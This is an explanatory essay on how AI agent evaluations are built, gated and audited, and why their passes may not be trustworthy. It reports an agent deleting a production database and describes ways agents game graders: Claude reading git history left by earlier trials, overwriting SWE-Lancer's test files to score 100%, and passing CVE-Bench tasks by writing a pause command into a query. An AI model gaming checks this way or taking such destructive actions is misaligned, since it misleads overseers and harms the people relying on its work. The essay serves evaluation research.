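# Can evals of AI agents be trusted as infrastructure?

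## What an agent eval is and what it means to rely on one

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, alerted the chief executive of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. By Crane's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the chief executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Railway later recovered the data.

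An eval, short for evaluation, is an automated test that gives an AI agent a task and grades what the agent does. Companies that build agents run many evals before a release and use the results to help decide whether to release the new version and how much it may do without supervision. The Railway reply relies on evals more heavily, as a reason to expect that a particular accident would not happen.

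### Agents and the cost of their mistakes

An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, that works through a task in steps by calling tools. A tool is software that the model can invoke by writing a request in a set format. For example, one tool might search the web, another run a command, and another issue a refund. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools, any memory the agent keeps, and the loop that runs them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The model writes a next step, which usually triggers a tool call, and the result or error message goes back to the model. This repeats until the agent stops on its own or reaches a limit on steps,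 time or cost. A run can take a handful of tool calls or thousands.

Some tools only read data, while others change the state, meaning the contents of files, databases or accounts. These state-changing calls are why an agent's errors tend to do more harm than a chatbot's. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only once somebody believes it and acts on it, and that person might notice the mistake first. When an agent refunds the wrong customer, the money is gone before anyone reads the transcript. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), an engineer's essay on evaluation infrastructure, includes a table comparing chatbot and agent testing that lists the safety concern as "a bad answer" for chatbots and "a bad action" for agents.

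Mistakes also build on one another, since each step starts from the state the last one left behind. They vary widely in severity too, which a pass-or-fail score does not record. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score zero on a task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the code repository. Whether anyone can undo a failure like the deletion depends on backups and delays in the systems the agent acts on, which the agent's developer may not control.

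### The parts of an eval

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the company that develops the Claude models, mentions an agent that books flights. Suppose a customer asks it for a seat on a Thursday flight. The task consists of that request, the starting conditions (which flights exist, which seats are free) and the criteria for success, here that a reservation for the customer exists at the end. The agent acts in a test environment, a simulated booking system with its own database, and a second language model may play the customer. The harness is the software that sets up this environment, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and the transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result.

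The grader then decides whether the trial passed, and the result can depend on what it checks. For example, the agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader that checks only the closing message would pass this trial, even though querying the database would show that the booking failed. Graders can be code, language models or human experts. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a valid result in a form its writer did not foresee. A language model can judge things like tone, but its marks vary and someone has to check them against human marks. Human experts give the most trusted verdicts, but they are slow and expensive.

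Because a model's output varies from run to run, teams usually put an agent through several trials of each task. A maintained collection of evals that a team runs together is a suite; for a customer-support agent it might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations to a human. What a suite measures is always the model and the scaffold working together. Swap in a new prompt or add a tool and, strictly speaking, a different agent is now under test. (The engineering literature makes this harder to follow than it should be, because Anthropic and others also call the scaffold an "agent harness".)

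### Tests, benchmarks and monitoring

Panayotov (2026) argues in *Evals are not tests* that it is misleading to see an eval as another of the automated tests software engineers have relied on for decades. In his terms, a test verifies an obligation, while an eval estimates a tendency. For example, a test might check that a system refuses any payment above a limit. That test gives the same result every time it is run, and a failure shows exactly what broke. An eval runs a component whose behaviour varies and reports how often the result is right. When the score drops, someone has to look for the cause.

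He illustrates this with a nightly report for an agent that writes up findings on discrepancies in financial records, using six cases with fifty runs each. In the sample report, every figure matches the record it cites in 298 of 300 runs, and the agent cites the relevant history in 293 of 300. A team can use these scores to reject a reworked prompt if it pushes the score below an agreed floor. But an analyst can't use them to decide whether a particular case is safe to close, because an average over 300 runs doesn't show whether any single run was correct. Panayotov advises using ordinary tested code, rather than the model, to enforce whatever must always hold. If the payment software itself enforces the limit, the agent can't exceed it, whatever it requests. Railway made this kind of repair after the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*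 reports that deletions through the company's programming interface now stay reversible for 48 hours, whether a person or an agent requests them.

The distinction is a little too sharp. An ordinary test also covers only the inputs its writer thought of, and a team can write an eval for a strict rule and demand a perfect score on it. But on the inputs it covers, a passing test of ordinary code shows that the code works until somebody changes it or its surroundings. An agent can pass a task and fail it an hour later with nothing changed, so even a perfect score is only a count of runs that went well. Panayotov himself accepts that some behaviour always stays inside the model, where no test can reach it, and he wants the eval score for that behaviour to count in the decision to ship.

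A public benchmark has the same parts as a company's own suite but serves a different purpose. It is a fixed set of tasks that everyone runs in the same way, so that buyers and researchers can compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives agents real bug reports from popular Python projects and runs each project's tests on the fix. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish the user's interest in such rankings from the builder's interest in whether the latest change broke something. The builder looks for sudden drops in the score, and its absolute level hardly matters. They add a third, scientific purpose, which is to establish what models in general can do. They consider it the most fragile because nobody has a rigorous definition of "reasoning" to measure against. An airline can learn rather little from a model's high rank about whether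 its own booking agent will behave correctly with its own tools and fare rules, so it needs to test the agent on tasks drawn from its own business.

Monitoring in production means watching the agent work with real users on real systems. It catches problems nobody thought to include in an eval suite. But Anthropic notes that these problems reach users before the team hears of them, and that live traffic has no known right answers to grade against. Evals can stop a bad release before it reaches anyone, but they "can create false confidence" when the tasks do not match what users do. Teams that take both seriously turn failures from live use into new tasks for the suite.

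### Evals as infrastructure

Engineers often use "evaluation infrastructure" to mean the harnesses, isolated environments and transcript stores used to run and record evals. Inspect AI and Harbor are good open-source examples. Such tools can work perfectly even when the tests they run are useless. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for qualifying agents for use in companies, points out that these frameworks define how an evaluation runs and what it records, but not what kind of deployment the record supports or how much human oversight that deployment needs.

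In the broader sense that matters for trust, infrastructure is something people base other decisions on without rechecking it each time, just as drivers cross a bridge without inspecting it. Eval results already have this role in many organisations, or are coming to have it. El Filali and Bedar list the decisions that depend on them: approving a deployment, widening an agent's scope, rolling back a version and granting an agent more autonomy. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) places evaluation at the boundary between training and deployment, where scores and safety records form the evidence for releasing a version. Regulators rely on evals too. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, though El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act offers little guidance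 on what that involves.

People rely on an eval most completely when they use it as a release gate, a rule that blocks a release unless the suite meets a set threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, defines such a gate formally. Its inputs are the verdicts on a set of test scenarios and a measure of how much of the agent's behaviour those scenarios cover. The gate returns "deploy" if the suite passes and coverage reaches the minimum, and "block" if the suite fails. An inconclusive result, or a pass with too little coverage, goes to a person for manual review. Because a person reviews only visibly weak evidence, this gate has no step for catching evidence that looks strong but is wrong.

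If nobody is going to recheck a pass, the verdicts behind it must be correct to begin with. A wrong pass lets a faulty agent through, and after repeated wrong failures a team learns to override the gate. The results must also be repeatable. An agent may take different steps each time, but a second run of the same suite on the same agent should lead to the same decision. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* gives the example of an average that moves by 2.4 points, which may be a real improvement or noise, and recommends reporting a margin of uncertainty with every score.

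Anyone who relies on the suite also needs to know what it covers, since a pass is evidence only about the kinds of situation the tasks contain. "We have evals for this" is a claim about coverage, and whether it is true depends on which agent is meant, what permissions it has, and which system it works on.

An eval suite needs upkeep even if the people who rely on it never inspect it themselves, and it ages faster than physical infrastructure such as a bridge. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent and found that its performance changed at times when no release was recorded, so a company that reran its evals only at each release could have been relying on results that no longer held. Changes in who reviewed the agent's work also affected the measurements, hiding a real improvement that showed up clearly only after an adjustment for the mix of reviewers. Anthropic found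 that upkeep went best when a dedicated team owned the core machinery and product teams and domain experts contributed most of the tasks.

### From a pass to a permission

A suite could meet these demands well enough for one decision but not for another. A team choosing the better of two prompts can use a fairly weak suite, because a mistake only lowers quality somewhat and the team can switch back. The suite has to be more reliable if the team treats a pass as sufficient reason to let the agent act on live systems.

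Kirgis and colleagues take apart a similar piece of reasoning. Benchmark scores inform deployment, they write, through a chain that leads from score to capability, and from capability to usefulness in the real world and to safe, reliable operation, and each link can break while the score stays the same. Where the decision is about letting an agent change state, it helps to divide the chain more finely. The inference has to get from the grader's verdict to what the agent really did in the test environment, and from there to what it will do on systems that people depend on. It needs five premises:

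1. The grader is right: a trial it passed is one in which the agent did the task.
2. In completing the task, the agent made no unauthorised change and broke no rule.
3. Later runs will go like the tested ones.
4. The tested system is the one in use, with the same model, scaffold, tools and permissions.
5. The agent acts the same in a test as it does in real use.

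## How an eval suite is built and maintained

Whether a passing suite supports these premises depends partly on how a team wrote and maintained the suite's tasks. Most of the decisions involved come up in building a single eval.

### One eval, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that talks to customers and can change their orders. A customer, Dana Reyes, has received a black desk lamp and wants to exchange it for the white version, which costs $4 more. The shop allows exchanges within 30 days of delivery, and the agent must get the customer's agreement before charging anything. This example resembles the retail tasks in τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks from Sierra, which builds such agents.

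The eval's author first seeds a test database with made-up records. Dana needs an account and a recent order with a black lamp in it, and the shop needs white lamps in stock. The author also gives Dana a second order for the same black lamp that is too old to exchange, because otherwise the eval couldn't detect an agent that picks the wrong order. Public benchmarks do this on a larger scale. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the second version of τ-bench, lists 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders in its retail database.

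The agent gets the same standing instructions as in production, including the exchange policy, and learns what Dana wants only from her messages. It also gets the production tools, connected to the test database. The task needs only a few of them, but the author should keep the refund and cancellation tools too, because the test can't show whether the agent would cancel an order by mistake if it has no way to cancel one.

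A second language model plays Dana, with instructions to ask for the white lamp, give an email address only if asked, turn down a refund and accept the extra $4. Simulated users also make mistakes. If the model playing Dana accepts a refund, the agent fails the task even though it did what the customer agreed to. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In their newer telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a mock phone and a fixed set of actions it can take on the phone, such as switching off airplane mode. The error rate in those tasks was 16%, with 6% critical errors.

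Next the author writes down what the database should contain after a correct exchange:

| Record | At the start | Expected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Order 5531, status | delivered | exchange requested |
| Order 5531, item | black lamp | white lamp |
| White lamps in stock | 3 | 2 |
| Charges for order 5531 | $45 | $45 and $4 |
| Order 5480 (the older one) | delivered, black lamp | no change |
| Everything else | as seeded | no change |

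A reference solution is a sequence of tool calls that should produce this end state: find Dana's account, open order 5531, look up the white lamp and make the exchange. The author runs it on a fresh copy of the database. If the grader passes the result, the task is solvable with the tools provided. The author should also check that the grader fails the untouched database. Barres and colleagues automate both checks. They assemble each telecom task from functions that create a fault, functions that repair it and assertions about the final state. Their software then confirms that the assertions hold after the full repair and that the task stays unsolved until the last repair step.

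Neither check helps if the author has misread the exchange policy. If the author runs the reference solution to produce the expected end state, any mistake in the solution ends up in the answer key too. Anthropic therefore suggests judging a task by whether two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it.

The grader can compare the database with the table in two ways. A goal check tests only whether order 5531 now contains the white lamp. A full-state comparison checks every record, so it also fails an agent that made the exchange and then cancelled the older order. The full comparison takes more care to write, because some fields, such as the time of the charge, differ in every correct run and the author has to exclude them. A wrong change to an excluded field could then go unnoticed. τ²-bench supports both approaches, and its telecom tasks use only goal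 checks, written as assertions about particular conditions.

Finally, the harness has to restore the environment to its starting state before the next trial, or the second trial will start with a white lamp already in the order. Leftover data can help an agent as well as confuse it. On some of Anthropic's internal tasks, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of changes to the code, from previous trials. Restoring the database may not be enough. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* lists the agent's retrieved memories, software versions, pending jobs and clocks among the things a restorable snapshot needs. If the test environment's clock uses the current date, Dana's order will pass the 30-day limit within weeks, and the agent will then fail the task for correctly refusing the exchange.

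### Choosing the graders

Comparing databases can't show whether Dana agreed to the $4 charge before the agent made it, because the records are the same whether or not the agent asked first. Code, a language model or a person has to read the transcript.

| Grader | Job in the exchange task | Cost | Precision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Compare the database records | Very low | Exact, and the same every time | Fails a valid result that its author did not foresee |
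| Language model | Judge whether Dana agreed before the charge | At least one model call per trial | Varies, and needs checking against human marks | Reads a vague rubric inconsistently, or makes up an answer when the transcript contains none |
| Human expert | Mark a sample of transcripts and settle disputed verdicts | Highest, and slow | The standard for the other two | Reviewers tire or disagree |

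Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it will do the job, using model graders where the question needs judgement, and using people mainly to check the model graders. Code can also check the transcript, but Anthropic found it too rigid to compare the agent's tool calls with the reference solution one by one, because agents regularly find valid routes that the task's author didn't think of, such as looking up the white lamp before opening the order. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* proposes grading transcripts mainly against conditions that must hold on any route, such as "no unsafe writes". For the shop, one such condition would be that the agent doesn't charge customers before they agree.

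The instructions for a model grader, usually called a rubric, need as much care as code. Harbor's *Judge Criteria*, part of the documentation for an open-source harness, shows rubrics made of separate criteria, which the grader can answer with yes or no, on a five-point scale or with a number up to 100. A yes-or-no question about one fact, such as whether the agent mentioned the $4 before calling the exchange tool, leaves less room for interpretation than a score out of 100 for helpfulness. Anthropic advises using a separate model call for each dimension and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough information. Even a careful author won't get the rubric right the first time. Red Hat describes a problem it calls criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but only work out their criteria while grading.

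The team also has to decide how to combine the graders' verdicts. It can require the agent to pass every grader, or it can add up weighted scores and set a threshold. Weighted scores suit development, because they distinguish an agent that found the right order but failed to make the exchange from one that failed immediately. They are a poor basis for deciding whether to let an agent change records, because points for a courteous tone can offset a wrong charge.

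### From one eval to a suite

A support agent's eval suite has to test more than smooth exchanges, but it can start small. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, though teams often put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds. A team with a live agent can find these failures in its bug tracker and support queue. Before launch, a team can start with what its developers already check by hand. A small suite is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Later the effects shrink, and detecting them takes more tasks and harder ones.

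Written policies are another source of tasks. The 30-day rule can be tested with one order delivered 29 days ago and another delivered 31 days ago. People who know the business can add cases that no one would find in the logs or the policy, and Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks. Software can also create many tasks by combining small faults. Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of phone and account faults, combined them into 2,285 telecom tasks and then picked a balanced set of 114. This method covers many combinations of the faults people thought of, but it can't add a new kind of fault.

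In some tasks the agent should refuse or ask a question. If Dana wants to exchange the lamp from the older order, the agent should decline. If she says only "my lamp", it should ask which order she means. A suite without such tasks rewards an agent for acting every time. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its Claude app. The model had to search when someone asked about the weather but answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. The team wrote evals for both kinds of question and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

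Refusal tasks need a different grader, because the expected end state is the same as the starting state. An agent that crashes on its first step leaves the database untouched and would pass a full-state comparison. The grader also has to check that the agent told Dana why it couldn't make the exchange. An agent that refuses every exchange would still pass, so each refusal task needs a matching task in which the exchange is allowed.

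Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which measure what an agent can do, from regression evals, which check that it can still do what it did before. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. A regression eval should pass almost every time, and a drop means that something has probably broken. Once the agent reliably handles a capability task, such as an exchange that involves two items and a gift card, that task moves to the regression suite.

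Capability and regression suites support different decisions. A score of 60% on a hard capability suite may be impressive progress, but it doesn't justify letting the agent handle customers' orders. The regression suite is the natural basis for a release gate.

### Running the suite: Inspect and Harbor

A team can write its own harness, but open-source ones now provide most of what it needs. One is Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. UK AISI describes an Inspect eval as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the exchange task, the dataset would hold Dana's request and the expected result, the solver would run the agent and the scorer would be the grader. The solver can be one of Inspect's built-in agents or an outside product such as Claude Code. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated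 from other systems. UK AISI's *Tutorial* also covers running many tasks in parallel, viewing the logs and scanning transcripts for refusals and other issues.

Harbor, from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, organises each task as a folder. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the folder holds an instruction, a definition of the environment, a solution and a test script. Harbor starts the environment, usually a container (an isolated package of files and software), and lets the agent work in it. The test script then inspects the result and writes a numerical reward to a file. A dataset is a collection of tasks, and a job can run several agents and models on several datasets.

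An agent that can read the test script might write its answer to fit the script. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that the new format prevents authors from accidentally copying tests into the container image, a common error in the older format. In *Evals with Harbor Framework* (2026), an engineer describes building a task in which the agent has to repair a ledger that turns records of model usage into customer charges. The grader stays hidden until the run is over.

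A team that uses Inspect can still run tasks written for Harbor, because UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of evals for Inspect, includes many from Harbor's registry. The registry also has a version of the latest τ-bench, Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026), with 375 tasks on airline, retail, telecom and banking support.

Neither harness can fix a bad task. Harbor's *Motivation & Design* reports that the graders in popular benchmarks had subtle errors because task authors copied complicated code from one task to the next.

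### From a suite to a release gate

Software teams usually review each change before merging it into the main version of the code. A gate adds an automatic eval run at that point. NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* gives a complete recipe. For every proposed change, the harness runs the suite on the current version and on the changed one, and a script compares the two scores. The script blocks the change if the score falls by more than a set amount. NVIDIA suggests three levels of strictness:

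| Level | Largest drop allowed | Runs per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 10 points | 1 | 50 |
| Standard gate | 5 points | 2 | 100 |
| High confidence | 3 points | 4 | All |

The worked example uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the recipe is better suited to checking a chatbot's accuracy than to checking whether an agent stays within its permissions. On 100 tasks, a five-point allowance lets through a change that breaks five tasks, and one of those could be the task that checks that the agent doesn't refund the wrong customer. The allowance also applies to each change separately, so four changes in a row could each lower the score by four points and pass, for a total drop of 16 points. A team can guard against both problems by adding a fixed minimum score and a short list of tasks that must pass every time. Repeated runs and the significance test in NVIDIA's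 tool help with a different problem, telling a real drop from chance variation.

The suite has to stay the same while a team compares two versions of the agent. Langfuse (2026), a company that sells tools for monitoring and testing AI applications, shows a gate for a support agent that specifies the exact date of the dataset to use. Otherwise, someone could add hard tasks between runs and the team could blame a prompt change for the lower score. The gate also reports unfinished runs separately from runs in which the agent got worse. This matters because a sandbox crash isn't evidence about the agent's performance.

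A gate can treat changes differently depending on their risk. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends letting low-risk changes through if they pass automated checks and sending high-risk ones to subject experts and business owners. For the shop, a reworded greeting would need only the automated checks, while a new tool for issuing refunds would go to the experts and owners no matter how well the agent scored.

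### What it costs to run

An agent eval costs more to run than an ordinary software test because every trial involves many model calls. On Princeton HAL's public *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, for example, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through the 50 tasks cost $17.85, or about 36 cents a task. Running DeepSeek R1 cost $30.18, or about 60 cents a task.

Those are 2025 models, and prices differ widely, but the cost of a suite is calculated the same way for any model. At 36 cents a trial, a suite of 200 tasks with five trials each costs about $360 to run. Testing the current version alongside the changed one doubles that, and a team that merges ten changes a day would spend about $7,200 a day on its gate. Few companies would pay that to check a support agent, so teams have an incentive to cut tasks or trials, which leaves less evidence behind each pass.

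Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* proposes a cheaper mix of tests, sorted by how many model calls they need: none for ordinary software tests, one for an eval of a single decision, and two or more for an eval of a whole task. Vercel, which sells hosting for web applications and agents, advises teams to use the cheapest kind that can catch the problem. An ordinary test can check that the exchange function rejects a 31-day-old order, but only a whole-task eval can show whether the agent finds the right order, asks about the $4 and then makes the exchange. A team might run the cheap tests on every change and save the full suite for releases.

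Evals run in sandboxes are also often slow, according to Harbor's documentation, because agents take many turns and each command takes time to run. The documentation suggests running trials in parallel on rented cloud machines, and its example command starts 32 at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't lower the bill, and people still need time to read transcripts and repair tasks.

### Keeping the suite in working order

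An eval suite can break even when nobody changes it. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, released repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. They had pinned the exact software versions inside the containers, but the tasks could still reach the internet. In nine tasks, something outside the container had changed since the task was built. Eight others gave the agent too little computing power or time for a valid approach to finish reliably. Some had instructions that didn't match their tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect.

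The repairs to the tasks raised the scores of most of the agents that the maintainers reran. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. A company that had blocked a release because of the old score would have been reacting partly to faults in the test. A team can catch many of these faults by rerunning the reference solutions every night. No agent is involved, so if a solution that used to pass now fails, the fault is in the task or its environment.

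Teams also have to pin the versions of the agent and the graders. When a user runs an agent from an outside registry in Harbor without naming a version, Harbor fetches the latest one, so the same command can test different software in different weeks. Harbor also lets users replace the grading model without editing the rubric, which is convenient, but scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. When a team has to change a grader or a task, it can rerun the previous version of the agent on the new suite to get a new baseline.

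Tasks that every agent fails and tasks that every agent passes both need review. If a current model fails a task in all of 100 trials, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than hard. Terminal-Bench supports this, since no task in it remains unsolved after the repairs. A task that agents always pass is still useful in the regression suite, but it can no longer show improvement. Qodo, which makes a code-review tool, was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding evals didn't capture the model's gains on longer work. It then built new evals for that work.

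A public task also loses value if its answer ends up in a model's training data. Private suites are safer from this, but a team that adjusts its prompts against the same 50 tasks for a year may end up with an agent that handles little else. A team can check for this by keeping a task the same and changing the conditions around it, as *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* recommends. For example, the team could make a tool fail at random or add an out-of-date document. If the score drops sharply, the agent had probably memorised one route through the task.

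These faults are hard to see in a score, so Anthropic doesn't take eval scores at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts. A reader can tell whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a good answer, but only if the harness has recorded enough. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* recommends recording, for each step, the tool, its inputs and result, the change in state, the permissions in force, and the versions of the model and the scaffold.

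Someone has to be responsible for this work. The same essay describes how a suite becomes neglected, with the tasks in one engineer's file, the grading prompts in a shared spreadsheet, and a green line on the dashboard that nobody can trace back to a run. Public benchmarks have outside users who look for faults. Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, helped fix 11 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic, among others, for corrections to the older τ-bench tasks. Even so, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. A company's private suite has far fewer readers, so its tasks are unlikely to be much cleaner.

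The suite also has to keep up with what goes wrong in real use. AWS warns that if a team never refreshes its test set, the agent can keep passing while new kinds of failure go undetected. Suppose the live agent mistakenly exchanges the lamp in a customer's older order. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* suggests removing personal data from the transcript, labelling the failure, attaching the record of what changed and adding the case to the regression suite. Before fixing the agent, the team should run the new task on the version that made the mistake. If that version passes every time, the task doesn't reproduce what caused the failure, and a later pass won't show that the fix worked.

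## Errors in graders and tasks

The first premise is that the agent did the task in every trial the grader passed. Most of the evidence on this comes from public benchmarks, because outsiders can read their tasks and rerun their graders. They have found both false passes, where the grader passes a trial but the agent didn't do the task, and false failures, where the grader fails a trial but the agent did the task.

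### Outcome validity and task validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a grader's verdict. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. SWE-bench Verified violates it when a wrong bug fix passes because the project's tests miss an edge case. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. τ-bench violates it in tasks where the agent should refuse a request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. As with the shop's refusal tasks, an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct, so it passes without looking up the ticket or knowing the fare rules.

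Because each condition says "if and only if", it can fail in either direction:

| | False pass | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome validity | A wrong bug fix passes because the tests skip an edge case | A correct bug fix fails because the tests expect a function name that the instructions never mention |
| Task validity | An agent that returns nothing passes a task about refusing a request | An agent with the right skills fails because a website limits how often it can connect |

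In the refusal task, the grader correctly finds that the database is in the expected state, but the pass isn't evidence that the agent can apply the fare rules. Comparing the database more carefully wouldn't change that.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled known faults and good practices into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results.

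Besides counting flawed benchmarks, the team measured how much some of the flaws changed scores. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the flaws raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. Returning nothing passes only 6% of the retail tasks, because fewer of them call for a refusal.

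The worst case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Its test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. By replacing them with tests that always pass, it could score 100% without solving any tasks.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, had the opposite problem. Its graders looked for particular elements on live websites that had since changed. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser and lowered one leading agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

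The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers what the database contains from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even where the database never ran it. That flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5 points. The team noticed another flaw when agents kept passing one kind of attack in mock runs, because they could contact a supposedly forbidden server directly without attacking the application. Overall, the checklist reduced the overestimation by 33 points.

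One item on the checklist is whether a grader that compares states checks irrelevant state as well as relevant state. Relevant state is the records the agent is supposed to change, and irrelevant state is everything else it could have changed. For a coding task, the grader would compare the files that should have stayed the same as well as those that should have changed. A goal check covers only the relevant state, so it misses unauthorised changes elsewhere.

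Another item requires the answer key to include every end state that a successful agent could reach. This gets harder as the grader compares more of the state. *SABER* (2025), which includes an audit of τ-bench, describes an airline booking that could correctly end with either no checked bags or three free ones. The answer key accepted only the first, so an agent that added the free bags failed. A task author can fix this by listing both end states.

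### Repairs to the benchmarks

*SABER* audited τ-bench and found errors in its answer keys. In one airline task, the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In a retail task, the key required exchanging an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. *SABER* estimates that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. Many instructions were also too vague. A simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two cards and the grader accepted only one.

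Correcting the airline tasks changed the results a great deal:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 Thinking 235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Each original score is an average of three runs over 50 tasks, and the scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 34 points. An airline that picked its model from the original scores could easily have rejected the best of the three.

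Corrections to τ-bench's faulty airline and retail answer keys did not reach an official version until 21 months after the benchmark's first release in June 2024. Its successor, τ²-bench, came out a year after the original with the faulty keys still in place, although Sierra had audited the simulated customers in every domain. The corrections were included in τ³-bench, which Barres, one of the maintainers, dates to 18 March 2026.

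The original version is still in circulation, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run still passes five of that version's 115 retail tasks. The grader's comparison works well when there is a change to check. When the researchers corrupted a single database write in a passing run, the score fell from 1 to 0. Princeton HAL offers a version of the airline set without the 24 tasks known to be faulty, which leaves 26.

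Other repairs are harder to judge. OSWorld has a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI updated SWE-Lancer's dataset in July 2025 so that it no longer needs an internet connection, but this change alone wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting the test files.

Even a repaired task produces wrong scores if the harness never calls the grader. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes such a fault on Princeton HAL's τ-bench leaderboard. The harness graded a general-purpose agent only when its conversations ended in certain ways, such as a transfer to a human, and recorded many of its other conversations as failures. Regrading this agent's runs on 41 tasks raised its accuracy from 30% to 43%. A competing agent's score barely changed because the harness had already graded its runs. In 23 of the ungraded runs, the general-purpose agent had made the database change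 the task required. But most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes whenever it leaves the database unchanged, so even the corrected score includes passes that may be weak evidence of the agent's ability.

The simulated systems have faults too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares the descriptions of tools in test environments with what their code does. In τ²-bench, the tool that adds mobile data to a customer's plan should work only on an active line, but someone had disabled that check. In AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions, the car rental tool repeats the rental's end time in its success message but doesn't store it, so a full-state comparison can't catch a wrong end time. In MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, graders looked for the message "POST request accepted" in the transcript instead of checking the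 records. Faults like these affect a verdict only when an agent's actions trigger them, and some may never come up.

### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing the original SWE-bench. Three professional developers independently reviewed each candidate problem, and OpenAI released 500 that they had judged to be sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged. At least 59.4% of the problems had material faults.

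The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. For example, one task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it could read type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

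A task can be faulty even when the agent's own work is poor. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for telling task faults from agent errors. The agent can't see the tests, so everything it needs to pass them must be in the prompt, the files provided or standard knowledge of the field. If the agent would have to guess what a test requires, the task is at fault.

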